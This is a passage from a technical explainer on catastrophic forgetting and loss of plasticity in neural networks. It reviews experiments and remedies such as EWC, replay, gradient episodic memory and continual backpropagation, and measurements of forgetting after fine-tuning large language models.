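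Suppose an image of a 1 now produces scores of −6 for "0", −4 for "1", 3 for "8" and 1 for "9". In the class-incremental setting, the answer is the digit with the highest score, which is 8. In the task-incremental setting, only the scores for 0 and 1 count, and −4 is higher than −6, so the answer is correct. The network may still separate 0 from 1 quite well, but it can no longer distinguish either of them from an 8. In the task-incremental setting, Van de Ven and Tolias also trained only the outputs for the current pair, which further protected the old outputs.

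A high score on split MNIST with the task known is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents forgetting. The pedestrian detector, whose learning is domain-incremental, should do better than the 59 percent score would lead one to expect, because pedestrians in Germany and Singapore look much more alike than the digits that share a label in split MNIST. A 2 and a 4 both count as "first of the pair" despite their different shapes, so what the network learns in one task is of little use in the next.

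### Which layers change, and how similar the tasks are

Forgetting occurs mostly in the layers nearest the output. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on two tasks in turn, for example five classes of small photographs and then five others. They then reset some layers to their weights from before the second task. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting those nearest the input made little difference. Freezing the early layers during training on the second task barely reduced performance on that task. The early layers detect edges and textures that both tasks can use, so training on the second task mainly disrupts the later layers, which combine those features into classes.

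Ramasesh and colleagues found that similarity between old and new classes reduced forgetting in one test and increased it in another. When a network learned to tell two kinds of vehicle apart, later training on two other vehicles caused less forgetting than later training on two animals. But when the first task included both animals and vehicles, later training on vehicles caused more forgetting of the old vehicle classes than of the old animal classes. The researchers attribute both results to how similarly the network represents the classes, rather than how similar they seem to a person. A network trained only on vehicles has not learned to represent animals separately, so animals activate the same neurons and training on them overwrites what the network learned about vehicles. A network that has already learned to separate the two can change how it processes one while leaving the other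 mostly unchanged.

Ramasesh and colleagues found the most forgetting when the tasks were moderately similar. The linear theory predicts the same peak for models with many spare weights, which gives some reason to trust the theory beyond the linear case.

### Experiments on loss of plasticity

All of these experiments test old tasks after new training. To measure loss of plasticity, researchers instead test each new task as the network learns it, over sequences long enough for a slow decline to appear. The best-known experiments, published by Dohare and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, used a long series of two-class tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network might learn to tell cats from dogs first, then beavers from geese. The researchers trained the networks on 600 small images of each class and tested them on 100 others. They reset the output layer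 at each new task so that old answers couldn't interfere. Accuracy still fell to the level of a linear model, so the decline came from the inner layers.

Another test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A network started with five classes and received five more at a time. All the old images stayed in its training data, so ordinary forgetting did not affect the results. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, because it had already trained on some of them. This advantage later disappeared, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was about 5 percent below that of the network trained from scratch.

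The last test was a control problem. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to walk by reinforcement learning while the friction between its feet and the ground changed every two million steps. The agent used proximal policy optimisation, a common on-policy method, which means it trained by reward on actions its current model had just produced. It performed well at first, then did worse and worse as the friction kept changing. Its performance eventually collapsed even when the friction stayed the same. A learning agent's behaviour changes the data it trains on. A robot that walks reaches positions that a robot that falls over never does, so its network has to learn from changing data even in a fixed environment.

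Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with a different method and task. Their agents, which estimate the future reward of each action, lost the ability to learn good policies when they cycled through a series of Atari games.

Loss of plasticity makes forgetting harder to repair. Rupam Mahmood, an author of the *Nature* paper, holds that an affected network also fails to relearn what it has forgotten, according to Amii (2024), the Alberta research institute behind the paper. If the pedestrian detector reached that state, retraining it on the German images wouldn't restore its old performance in Germany.

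### Signs inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that were losing plasticity. The first was that neurons became inactive. Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs a neuron's input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a neuron's input is negative for every image, its output is always 0, and so is the gradient for its incoming weights. Gradient descent then leaves those weights unchanged, and the neuron stays inactive unless earlier layers change enough to make its input positive for some images. Mahmood told Amii that as many as 90 percent of a network's neurons can become inactive over long training.

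The weights also grew. A step of fixed size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion than a small one, and large weights can make the loss surface so steep in places that training becomes unstable. Finally, the features became less diverse. If the outputs of 100 neurons all rise and fall together, the next layer gets no more information from them than from one neuron, which leaves it less to use for learning a new task.

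These changes may be symptoms of a network's lost ability to learn rather than its causes. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues attribute the loss to a change in the curvature of the loss function at the start of a new task. In a network that can still learn, the loss function curves noticeably in many directions, so gradient descent has many useful ways to move the weights. They found that most of this curvature vanishes before a network fails on a new task. The loss function is then nearly flat in those directions, which makes gradient descent ineffective.

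### Continual backpropagation

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues proposed starts from the observation that networks learn well when their weights are small and random. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, uses random weights only at the beginning. Continual backpropagation keeps adding a few throughout training. After each ordinary training step, it does the following in every inner layer:

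1. Update a usefulness score for each neuron, which is a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Set aside all neurons that are too new to judge.
3. Pick a very small share of the remaining neurons, starting with the lowest scores.
4. Give each of these new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, and restart its age and score.

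A neuron with an average output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.1 scores 2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.2, while a dead neuron scores 0. With 1,000 neurons in a layer and a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, the algorithm replaces one neuron every ten steps. The new neuron's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't change the network's output at first. These weights also give it a score of 0, so without the protection period the algorithm would replace it before it had learned anything.

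Continual backpropagation maintained performance on the long series of ImageNet pairs and largely closed the gap on CIFAR-100. The simulated ant also kept walking well when trained with the algorithm and a small penalty on large weights.

Later tests by some of the same researchers found limits to continual backpropagation. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 1,000 tasks of permuted MNIST. With 100 neurons per layer, continual backpropagation held its accuracy steady, but not when the network also used layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer to a common average and spread. This is a serious limitation because transformers, the type of network behind large language models, normally use layer normalisation. Accuracy also fell over the first few tasks in networks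 with only ten neurons per layer, where replacing one neuron discards a tenth of the layer.

Their alternative resets individual weights. It multiplies each weight's size by the size of its gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, then gives the lowest-scoring weights new random values. This kept accuracy steady in all four combinations of network size and normalisation. Setting the same weights to zero instead didn't preserve plasticity.

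The method worked less well on a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time. With standard layer normalisation, the transformer ended almost ten percent behind one trained from scratch. Much of the gap came from a scaling factor in the normalisation that shrank during training, which reduced the gradients. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues rewrote the formula to keep the factor near 1, which cut the gap to four percent. Resetting weights narrowed the gap further but did not close it, and continual backpropagation became unstable on the last task.

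*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) presents a rival method that resets a neuron when it appears to have effectively stopped firing. In the paper's own comparison, this method beat the others, whose results depended heavily on tuning. That dependence on tuning is a practical problem for a control system that has to keep learning in use, because nobody can tune the settings on tasks that haven't arrived yet.

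Richard Sutton, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company set up to build agents that keep learning. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't support this. They measure how well a network learns new tasks, and the CIFAR-100 test avoids forgetting by keeping all the old data. The 2025 comparison, which Sutton also co-authored, states that there is no evidence that the reset methods prevent forgetting and that they probably make it worse. A neuron that matters only for German streets looks useless during training in Singapore, so the algorithm may erase it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest scoring each neuron's usefulness on old data as well, but they did not test this.

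### Artificial tasks and gradual change

Experiments on small task sequences are easy to control and need little compute. A laboratory can repeat one thirty times with different random initial weights, which would be impractical with a large model. But the amount of forgetting depends on design choices that have little to do with real use.

Experiments that start from random weights may overstate how much modern systems forget, because most of those systems start from a pretrained network. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington objected to starting from random weights because people bring a great deal of knowledge to a new task. They first trained a network on a broad random sample of its subject, and found that it then learned new items with much less interference. Permuting the pixels of an image to create a new task is also unrealistic. Weather and location change how a street looks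 to a camera, but they don't rearrange the pixels, and a network that has to relearn where every pixel belongs can reuse very little of what it learned before.

Abrupt switches between tasks are another such choice. Liu and Mou found less loss of plasticity when tasks change gradually. They made the change gradual by inserting intermediate stages. For permuted images, they blended the old and new versions of each picture, and for tasks with random labels, they faded the old label out before fading the new one in. They also tried a more general method, which gradually shifts the mix of examples from the old task to the new one. For the pedestrian detector, this would mean training on 90 percent Singaporean and 10 percent Brazilian images, then 80 and 20, and so on.

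Liu and Mou's explanation is that training leaves the weights at the bottom of a valley in the loss. A sudden change of task replaces the whole landscape and may leave the weights in a poor valley, whereas a small change moves the valley only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. They prove this under the assumptions that the valley is steep enough on all sides and that each change is close to zero. They recommend the method for tasks that switch abruptly in practice, such as moving a robot to a new building, but it only works if the developers still have the old data and don't need the robot to work in the new building straight away.

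### Plasticity in language models

However, abrupt switches can't be the whole explanation. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight transformers on ordinary text in eight languages, one language at a time. The models had between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the table that turns words into numbers. They trained on 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in each language before moving to the next, and after Russian, the last language, they started again with English. At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

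Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse from the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The largest model improved by more than 1.5 percent at first, because knowing other languages helped. The declines were small enough that differences between the languages could hide them, and much less severe than the collapse seen in the ImageNet pairs.

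The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which each model began to get worse:

number of tasks before decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

A model ten times as large can therefore train on about 6.7 times as many tasks before it starts to decline. For one billion weights, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion, about 9 trillion tokens. These figures are roughly consistent with Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that models with one billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, and saw no consistent sign of this in models with seven billion. But the larger figure is an extrapolation to a model more than twenty times the size of any in the experiment, and the formula already fits some of the smaller models poorly.

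Three of the smaller models also trained on all eight languages mixed together, with no switches. They lost plasticity too, though the largest of the three did so more slowly, falling back to its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in sequence. Shuffling the data, which protects a network from forgetting, therefore isn't enough to preserve its ability to learn. The Vietnamese test is itself an abrupt switch, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would have trouble with a new language that arrived gradually.

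The warning signs from earlier work were unreliable in these models. In one with 53 million weights, more than 95 percent of the neurons in one layer became nearly inactive, but in the model with 12 million weights, the share of inactive neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its ability to learn kept getting worse. Average weight size was no more reliable. In a model with 106 million weights, it fell for twelve cycles after the ability to learn had begun to decline. A developer who wants to know whether a network can still learn would therefore have to train a copy on something new and compare the result with those from earlier copies.

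## Comparative tests of remedies for forgetting

Researchers have tried to prevent forgetting by changing the loss, the gradient, the training data or the network's architecture. Newer methods keep memories outside the weights, or in groups of weights that change at different speeds. Researchers usually compare a method with joint training, in which one network trains on the shuffled data of all tasks. Joint training needs all the old data, though, and retraining takes longer with every new task.

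### Penalties on changing the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving each weight away from its old value, and the penalty is stronger for weights that matter more to the old task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) compares this penalty to a spring whose stiffness differs from weight to weight.

The stiffness comes from an approximation of the old loss. Once training on the old task has finished, the damage from moving a weight depends mainly on the curvature of that loss. A full description of the curvature has a term for every pair of weights, or about 600 billion terms for a network with 1.1 million weights. EWC keeps only one term per weight:

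total loss = new loss + ½ × λ × sum of F × (weight − old weight)²

The sum runs over all weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F is the Fisher information, an estimate of the curvature for one weight. To calculate it, the algorithm runs the trained network on old examples, takes the gradient of the log-probability of the network's answer, squares it and averages the results. After this extra pass over the old data, the developers can delete the data and keep only two extra numbers per weight, the old value and F.

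For example, suppose that the old loss is ½(9a² + b²), that both weights are 0 after the old task, and that the new loss is ½(a + b − 2)². Training can end in three different places:

| Method | a | b | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights (strength 4.33) | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| EWC (λ = 1) | 0.105 | 0.947 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

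EWC mostly changes b, because the old task's loss is nine times as sensitive to a as to b. Penalizing changes to a and b equally, with the same protection for the old task, leaves about twice the error on the new one.

In this example the penalty happens to equal the old loss, so EWC finds the same weights as joint training. EWC does worse on the toy detector, where the output for the German pedestrian depends on w1 + w2. Raising w2 could make up for lowering w1, but its penalty omits the term that links the two weights. With λ = 1, training on the mailbox lowers w1 from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves w2 at 0.5. The output is then 0.75 for the pedestrian and 0.25 for the mailbox, although w1 = 0, w2 = 1 would be correct for both.

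Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST. With plain training, the network forgot the old tasks, and an equal penalty on all weights kept it from learning new ones well. With EWC, it learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in error. They also trained game-playing agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With plain training, the total for all ten games stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned several games but didn't score as high as ten separate networks. One reason was that EWC left some important weights unprotected. Weight changes that should have been harmless according to the Fisher information still lowered the agents' scores.

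*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on permuted and rotated digits, while slightly slowing new learning. But these tests suit EWC. In the comparison by van de Ven and Tolias, where the network was not given the task's identity, EWC reached 94 percent accuracy on permuted MNIST, against 79 for plain training and 98 for joint training. On split MNIST it reached only 64 percent, 5 points above plain training. The theory by Shan and colleagues may explain this gap. Permuted images have few features in common, so a network can learn each task with largely different weights, while the tasks in split MNIST use the same pen strokes as evidence for different answers.

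EWC's results also depend on tuning. When the task was known, it scored 99 percent on split MNIST, but only with penalties several orders of magnitude stronger than researchers usually try. Van de Ven and Tolias believe this explains why several other papers reported poor results for EWC on the same test.

### Preserving the old outputs

A penalty can also apply to the network's outputs, leaving the weights free to change in any way that keeps the old answers. This is a use of distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, proposed a version that needs no old data:

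1. Run the old network on the new task's images and record its probabilities for the old classes.
2. Add outputs for the new classes and train only those at first.
3. Train all the weights to give the correct new labels and also reproduce the recorded probabilities.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than the old network's top answer. If the network gives a photograph a 90 percent chance of being a dog, 9 percent a wolf and 1 percent a car, the 9 percent reflects the resemblance it has learned between dogs and wolves. Li and Hoiem increase the influence of small probabilities by taking square roots and rescaling, which changes these figures to 70, 22 and 7 percent.

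Learning without forgetting trains almost as fast as ordinary fine-tuning. Li and Hoiem tested it on a classifier that scored 57.0 percent on ImageNet and was then trained to recognise bird species. Its ImageNet score fell to 50.9 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 54.7 with learning without forgetting and 55.3 with joint training. All three did about equally well on birds. The gap between learning without forgetting and joint training was wider in a deeper network, where they scored 60.6 and 68.6 percent on ImageNet.

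Learning without forgetting requires images from the new task to resemble the old ones enough that the old network's outputs on them reflect what it learned. When the second task was handwritten digits, the method ended 7 points below joint training on ImageNet, because the network's outputs on digits contain little information about how it recognises dogs. On permuted MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias found it worse than no protection. For the pedestrian detector, American streets probably resemble German ones enough for the method to help, but it would also preserve the German detector's errors, such as a tendency to mistake mailboxes for people.

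### Correcting the gradient

Gradient episodic memory stores some examples of each old task and uses them to check every training step. If the gradient on the stored examples and the gradient on the new batch have a negative dot product, the algorithm replaces the new gradient with the closest one that wouldn't raise the old loss. With one old task, the formula is:

corrected gradient = new gradient − [(new · old) / (old · old)] × old gradient

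For the toy detector's opposed gradients, (−0.1, −0.1) for Germany and (0.4, 0) for the United States, the corrected gradient is (0.2, −0.2). The step now lowers w1 and raises w2 by the same amount, so the pedestrian's output stays at 0.9. If the algorithm checks every step from the start of American training, with a step size of 0.01, only the first step increases the error on the German example, because the German gradient is still zero at that point. Training then ends near w1 = 0, w2 = 0.995, which is almost correct for both examples and which EWC can't reach at any penalty strength.

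With several old tasks, the algorithm must satisfy one condition per task, so it solves a small optimisation problem at each step. Calculating a separate gradient for every old task takes most of the computation. On twenty tasks of rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured a training time of 135 seconds, compared with 11 for plain training and 169 for their version of EWC.

The extra time improved accuracy. After one pass through the data, gradient episodic memory reached 0.86, slightly more than training on shuffled data, while EWC reached 0.55. After five passes, gradient episodic memory and shuffled training were equally accurate. Gradient episodic memory's performance depends on how much it stores, though. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 0.49 with 200 stored images and 0.65 with 5,120.

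A-GEM, a version that needs less computation, combines all the old tasks into one condition. It did poorly in later comparisons, where training directly on the same stored examples worked better and took less computation. This is probably because A-GEM's correction only stops the loss on old tasks from rising, while training on old examples also lowers it.

### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples, stored in a buffer, into the new training batches. It is a partial form of joint training, which *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) treats as replay with an unlimited buffer. A training step takes the same amount of computation in both methods if the batches are equally large.

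A limited replay buffer needs a rule for which examples to keep. Reservoir sampling gives every example seen the same chance of being in the buffer. If the buffer holds 1,000 images, the 100,000th image has a 1 percent chance of entering and replacing a random one. Rare cases, such as pedestrians on highways, therefore get very few places. A balanced buffer reserves equal space for each class or source. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) does this for image generators, so each generator's share shrinks as new ones come out. A buffer of 10,000 images holds 2,000 from each of five generators, but only 500 from each of twenty. In the paper's tests, replay greatly reduced forgetting and took much less computation than full retraining.

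The proportion of old examples also matters. In tests with robot arms, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found that the highest replay rate, 0.5, gave the best backward transfer but made the robots worse at learning new tasks.

Developers can't always keep old data, because privacy rules may forbid it or another company may own the data. Storage costs are rarely the obstacle for image collections of the size researchers use. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of storing one standard benchmark at no more than 6 cents a month, and the cost of a single training run on it at about 100 dollars. Video from a fleet of cars takes far more space to store, but also far more computing to train on.

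Generated replay avoids storing examples by training a second network to imitate the old data. A copy of the old main network labels the imitations. This works well for handwritten digits, which are easy to imitate. For photographs, *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) found it little better than no protection when the task was unknown. Generating the activity of the inner layers instead of whole images worked better. Methods with a generator used up to three times as many weights as the others, and the generator can also forget, so it has to train on its own imitations too.

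### Reserving weights for each task

A network can't forget a task if later training never changes the weights that the task uses. Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues proposed in 2016, freeze the existing neurons and add new ones for each task. The new neurons receive input from the old ones, so they can reuse old features. Li and Hoiem point out that such methods add many weights, which can be hard to train when the new task has little data. In their test of a related design, the network kept its 57.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet but reached only 54.0 percent on birds, compared with 57.7 percent for learning without forgetting.

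Masks reserve parts of a network for each task without enlarging it. A mask switches some neurons off, either at random or in a pattern learned during training. Learned masks can perform nearly as well as replay. *Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development mechanism* reports results on CIFAR-100 in twenty steps of 85.0 percent for learned masks, 86.6 percent for DER++, which combines replay with distillation, and 89.3 percent for the paper's own method.

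Reserved weights are useful only if the system can identify which task it faces. A car can look up its country by satellite navigation, so the developers could ship one detector for Germany and another for Singapore. But fog and dusk aren't labelled in this way, and separate detectors can't learn from each other's data.

### Results on the same benchmark

Van de Ven and colleagues compared all four approaches on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. They used nearly the same network for every method and had already trained its early layers on similar photographs. The replay buffer held 100 images per class, a fifth of the training data. The figures are the final accuracy in percent:

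| Method | Task known | Task unknown, same labels | New classes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| A-GEM | 73.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Replay of stored images | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Replay of generated images | 71.4 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Replay of generated inner activity | 79.1 | 30.3 | 25.8 |
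| Random masks | 69.9 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Separate small networks | 76.8 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When the task is known, dividing the same number of weights among ten separate networks, which can't forget anything, gives 76.8 percent accuracy. Most methods look successful in this setting, but only Learning without Forgetting and the replay of internal activity did better than the separate networks. With the other methods, learning one task didn't help enough with other tasks to make up for the forgetting that remained.

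The differences are much larger when the task is unknown. Replay of stored images closed about 70 percent of the gap between plain and joint training in both of the harder settings. EWC closed 11 percent when the labels stayed the same and only 1 percent when new classes arrived. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that penalties fail with new classes because the network is never trained on old and new classes together, whereas replay puts both in the same batch. With a penalty, the network may perfectly retain the ability to tell a cat from a dog and a cow from a horse but never learn to tell a cat from a cow.

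These results agree with Knoblauch and colleagues' argument that a method needs some memory of the old tasks to avoid forgetting. The middle column is the closest match for the pedestrian detector. However, its tasks give the same label to unrelated objects, as in split MNIST, and even joint training gets fewer than half the images right.

### Storing examples and retraining

GDumb is a deliberately crude baseline. It stores a limited, class-balanced set of examples as data arrives, and trains a new network from scratch on them only when it has to make predictions. In *GDumb*, Prabhu et al. (2020) compared it with many recent methods and found that it did best in almost all the experiments, often by a large margin, even in settings designed for the other methods. Because GDumb carries over nothing from its previous network, methods that lose to it must be gaining very little from what they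 try to preserve.

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained continually on a stream of data learned worse features than those produced by a fixed random transformation of the pixels, which they paired with a simple linear classifier. The random transformation can't forget because it never changes. Like GDumb, this result shows that a remedy for forgetting can beat plain training by a wide margin and still be a poor way to build a classifier.

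GDumb had an unfair advantage because its training time was unlimited. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues therefore gave every method the same amount of computation per step, but let them all keep every old image. In the largest test, a network already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet had to learn 1,000 more. New images arrived in twenty portions of 60,000. After each portion, the network could process 600,000 images, which by the end was a quarter of all the stored data.

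Methods with extra calculations had to take fewer training steps. Distillation needs the outputs of the old network as well, so it got 267 steps instead of 400. Methods that search for the most useful old examples got 200. None of them beat a simple baseline that trained on stored images drawn at random, with equal numbers from each class:

| Test | Plain replay | Best distillation method |
|---|---|---|
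| 1,000 new ImageNet classes, mixed together | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| 1,000 new ImageNet classes, arriving in groups | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Photographs of landmarks, in order of upload | 35.7% | 26.4% |

The gap on the landmark photographs shrank from 11.4 points with a small computing budget to 3.9 points with a budget ten times as large. More elaborate methods may therefore be worth using when computing is plentiful and old data is scarce, but developers who can keep their data usually have plenty of it and limited computing.

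Training only the last layer also reduces computation. Even with three times as many steps, it scored 23.7 points lower than training the whole network. The gap fell to 9.5 points when the network had much broader pretraining, because its fixed features already suited the new images.

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues also trained a model only after all the data had arrived, using the entire computing budget at once. It was more accurate than every continual method, but this approach provides no updated models while the data is still arriving. Retraining after each of the twenty portions, with a budget that grew in step with the data, would take 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 units of computing, compared with 20 for replay.

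Replay becomes more like retraining as the buffer grows. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) tested a buffer of 80 examples with only five new examples arriving at a time. Forgetting largely disappeared, but most of each update then consisted of old data. The paper no longer counts this as continual learning, though the distinction doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a reliable detector.

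Joint training isn't always best when computing is limited. In the robot-arm tests, it scored 82.6 on one-arm tasks and 83.2 on two-arm tasks, and well-tuned replay did better with the same amount of computing. The paper attributes this to conflicts between skills learned at the same time. Starting from a large pretrained model also helps. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two pretrained robot models with small replay buffers succeeded at 84 and 94 percent of simulated tasks and forgot far less than three smaller models, which succeeded at 61 to 77 percent.

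### Notes outside the weights

A language model with frozen weights can learn from experience by keeping notes. After each task, an agent (a model that uses tools for multi-step work) writes down what it has learned, and a program later adds relevant notes to its context window. Nothing stored in the weights is lost, because they don't change, but interference can still occur outside them when a note that helps with one kind of task misleads the model on another.

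In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep notes across a series of code-repair tasks. Giving the agent only notes from the same family of tasks raised its average score from 0.713 to 0.816, although the stored notes were the same. In 27 further sequences, an agent with separate notes scored 0.063 higher than one with shared notes and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its notes, so sharing notes was slightly worse than not updating them. As with masks, the remedy depends on recognising which task the agent faces.

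*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa et al., 2026) found that simply leaving earlier experience in an agent's context window worked better than dedicated memory systems. It tested agents in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and strategic games. The tasks in each field share a hidden structure that an agent can discover over time, such as an opponent's habits. Agents often drew conclusions too quickly from their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned.

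*SCLATE* (2026) reports slightly more favourable results. Across ten models and 346 rounds of work, every form of memory beat having none, but adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. These results are compatible with those of Asawa et al., since an agent can benefit from remembering its experience without an elaborate system to manage it.

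Several newer benchmarks are designed to separate learning from the model's existing ability. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has agents build a collection of skills over sequences of 100 tasks, then compares their scores with those on the same tasks done independently. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) freezes the model's weights but lets agents keep their tools and notes, and requires them to pass each level to reach the next. AgentCL, as *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it, uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether agents can combine lessons from different tasks.

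Notes work for knowledge that people or models can put into words, such as the layout of a program or the steps of a procedure. Much of what a pedestrian detector learns about shapes and shadows can't be put into words, so its developers still have to change its weights.

### Memories that change at different speeds

An ordinary language model's context changes with every word, while its weights stop changing after training. *Nested Learning* (2025), from researchers at Google, proposes a "continuum memory system" that adds groups of weights that update at intervals between these two extremes. One group might change every few hundred words and another only after a million. New information affects the fast groups first, while the slow groups keep older knowledge for longer.

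The paper's prototype, Hope, combines this system with memories that influence their own learning. Each memory uses its current contents to produce the target for its next update, and one memory controls the size of the update steps (*VisionHOPE*, 2026). *VisionHOPE* applies a simpler version of this idea to images.

*Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) borrows the idea of medium-term and long-term memories from nested learning but not the architecture. It builds these memories for language agents as stores of earlier prompts and replies. The system could reuse a stored reply for 47.7 percent of its 310 test prompts, which suggests that the stores can save computation but provides little evidence about forgetting in a network's weights.

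*Nested Learning* compares Hope with transformers and recurrent networks on language tasks, and measures how the number of memory levels affects performance on long documents. Hope's slow weights still change eventually, so its design doesn't guarantee that old knowledge survives. The image comparisons by van de Ven and colleagues and by Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues predate Hope, so they don't test whether it forgets less than plain replay with the same amount of computation.

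## Fine-tuning experiments on large models

Large language models go through several rounds of training before release. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems or specialise in a field such as programming. Each later round changes the same weights, so it could cause forgetting. But the model starts these rounds with broad knowledge instead of random weights, and developers usually train it on a mixture of subjects. Experiments on small networks therefore can't show how much a large model forgets in practice.

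### Counting the answers that change

Comparing a model's average score before and after training can hide a lot of forgetting. If a model loses 15 correct answers on a 100-question test and gains 10 others, its score drops by only 5 points, but the 10 new answers don't help someone who needs one of the 15. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They define forgetting as the share of all questions whose answers changed from right to wrong after training, and backward transfer as the share that changed from wrong to right, so their backward transfer can't be negative.

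Most of the tests are multiple-choice, and a lucky guess that later becomes a wrong one looks like forgetting. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. With four options, a guessing model gets one question right for every three it gets wrong, so its lucky guesses amount to a third of its errors. The correction is:

chance forgetting = [error before / (k − 1)] × error after

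corrected forgetting = raw forgetting − chance forgetting, or 0 if this is negative

If a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 percent and no answer changes from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 0.10. Chance forgetting is (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 0.02, which leaves 0.08 after correcting for chance. The paper gives about 6 percent for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula. By the same reasoning, the model got 0.80 − 0.20/3 = 73 percent of the answers right without guessing before training, and it lost about a ninth of these.

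A changed answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge, because it may only have become worse at producing it when asked. The tests also sampled answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would change some of its uncertain answers, and the correction accounts only for pure guesses.

### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, which cover subjects from law and physics to common sense. They describe most of the forgetting as low to moderate. The table gives some of their results, as percentages of all questions:

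| Model after training | Further training | Known before | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion weights | Pretraining on code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Math, 7 billion | Pretraining on mathematics | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | Following instructions | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | Reasoning | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| s1.1, 32 billion | Reasoning, small dataset | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
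| OpenMath2, 8 billion | Mathematics, large dataset | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Intellect-2, 32 billion | Reasoning, large-scale reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

OpenMath2 is a clear exception to the "low to moderate" forgetting, as the share of questions it answered correctly, adjusted for guessing, fell from 54.5 to 21.1 percent. Intellect-2 showed almost no forgetting, but Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly changed the model, since it improved very little on the mathematics it was trained for.

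Losses also varied by subject. After training to follow instructions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot about 15 percent of the answers on general knowledge and on a "culture" category of sports and film questions. In mathematics, it forgot 4.5 percent and gained 15.9 percent.

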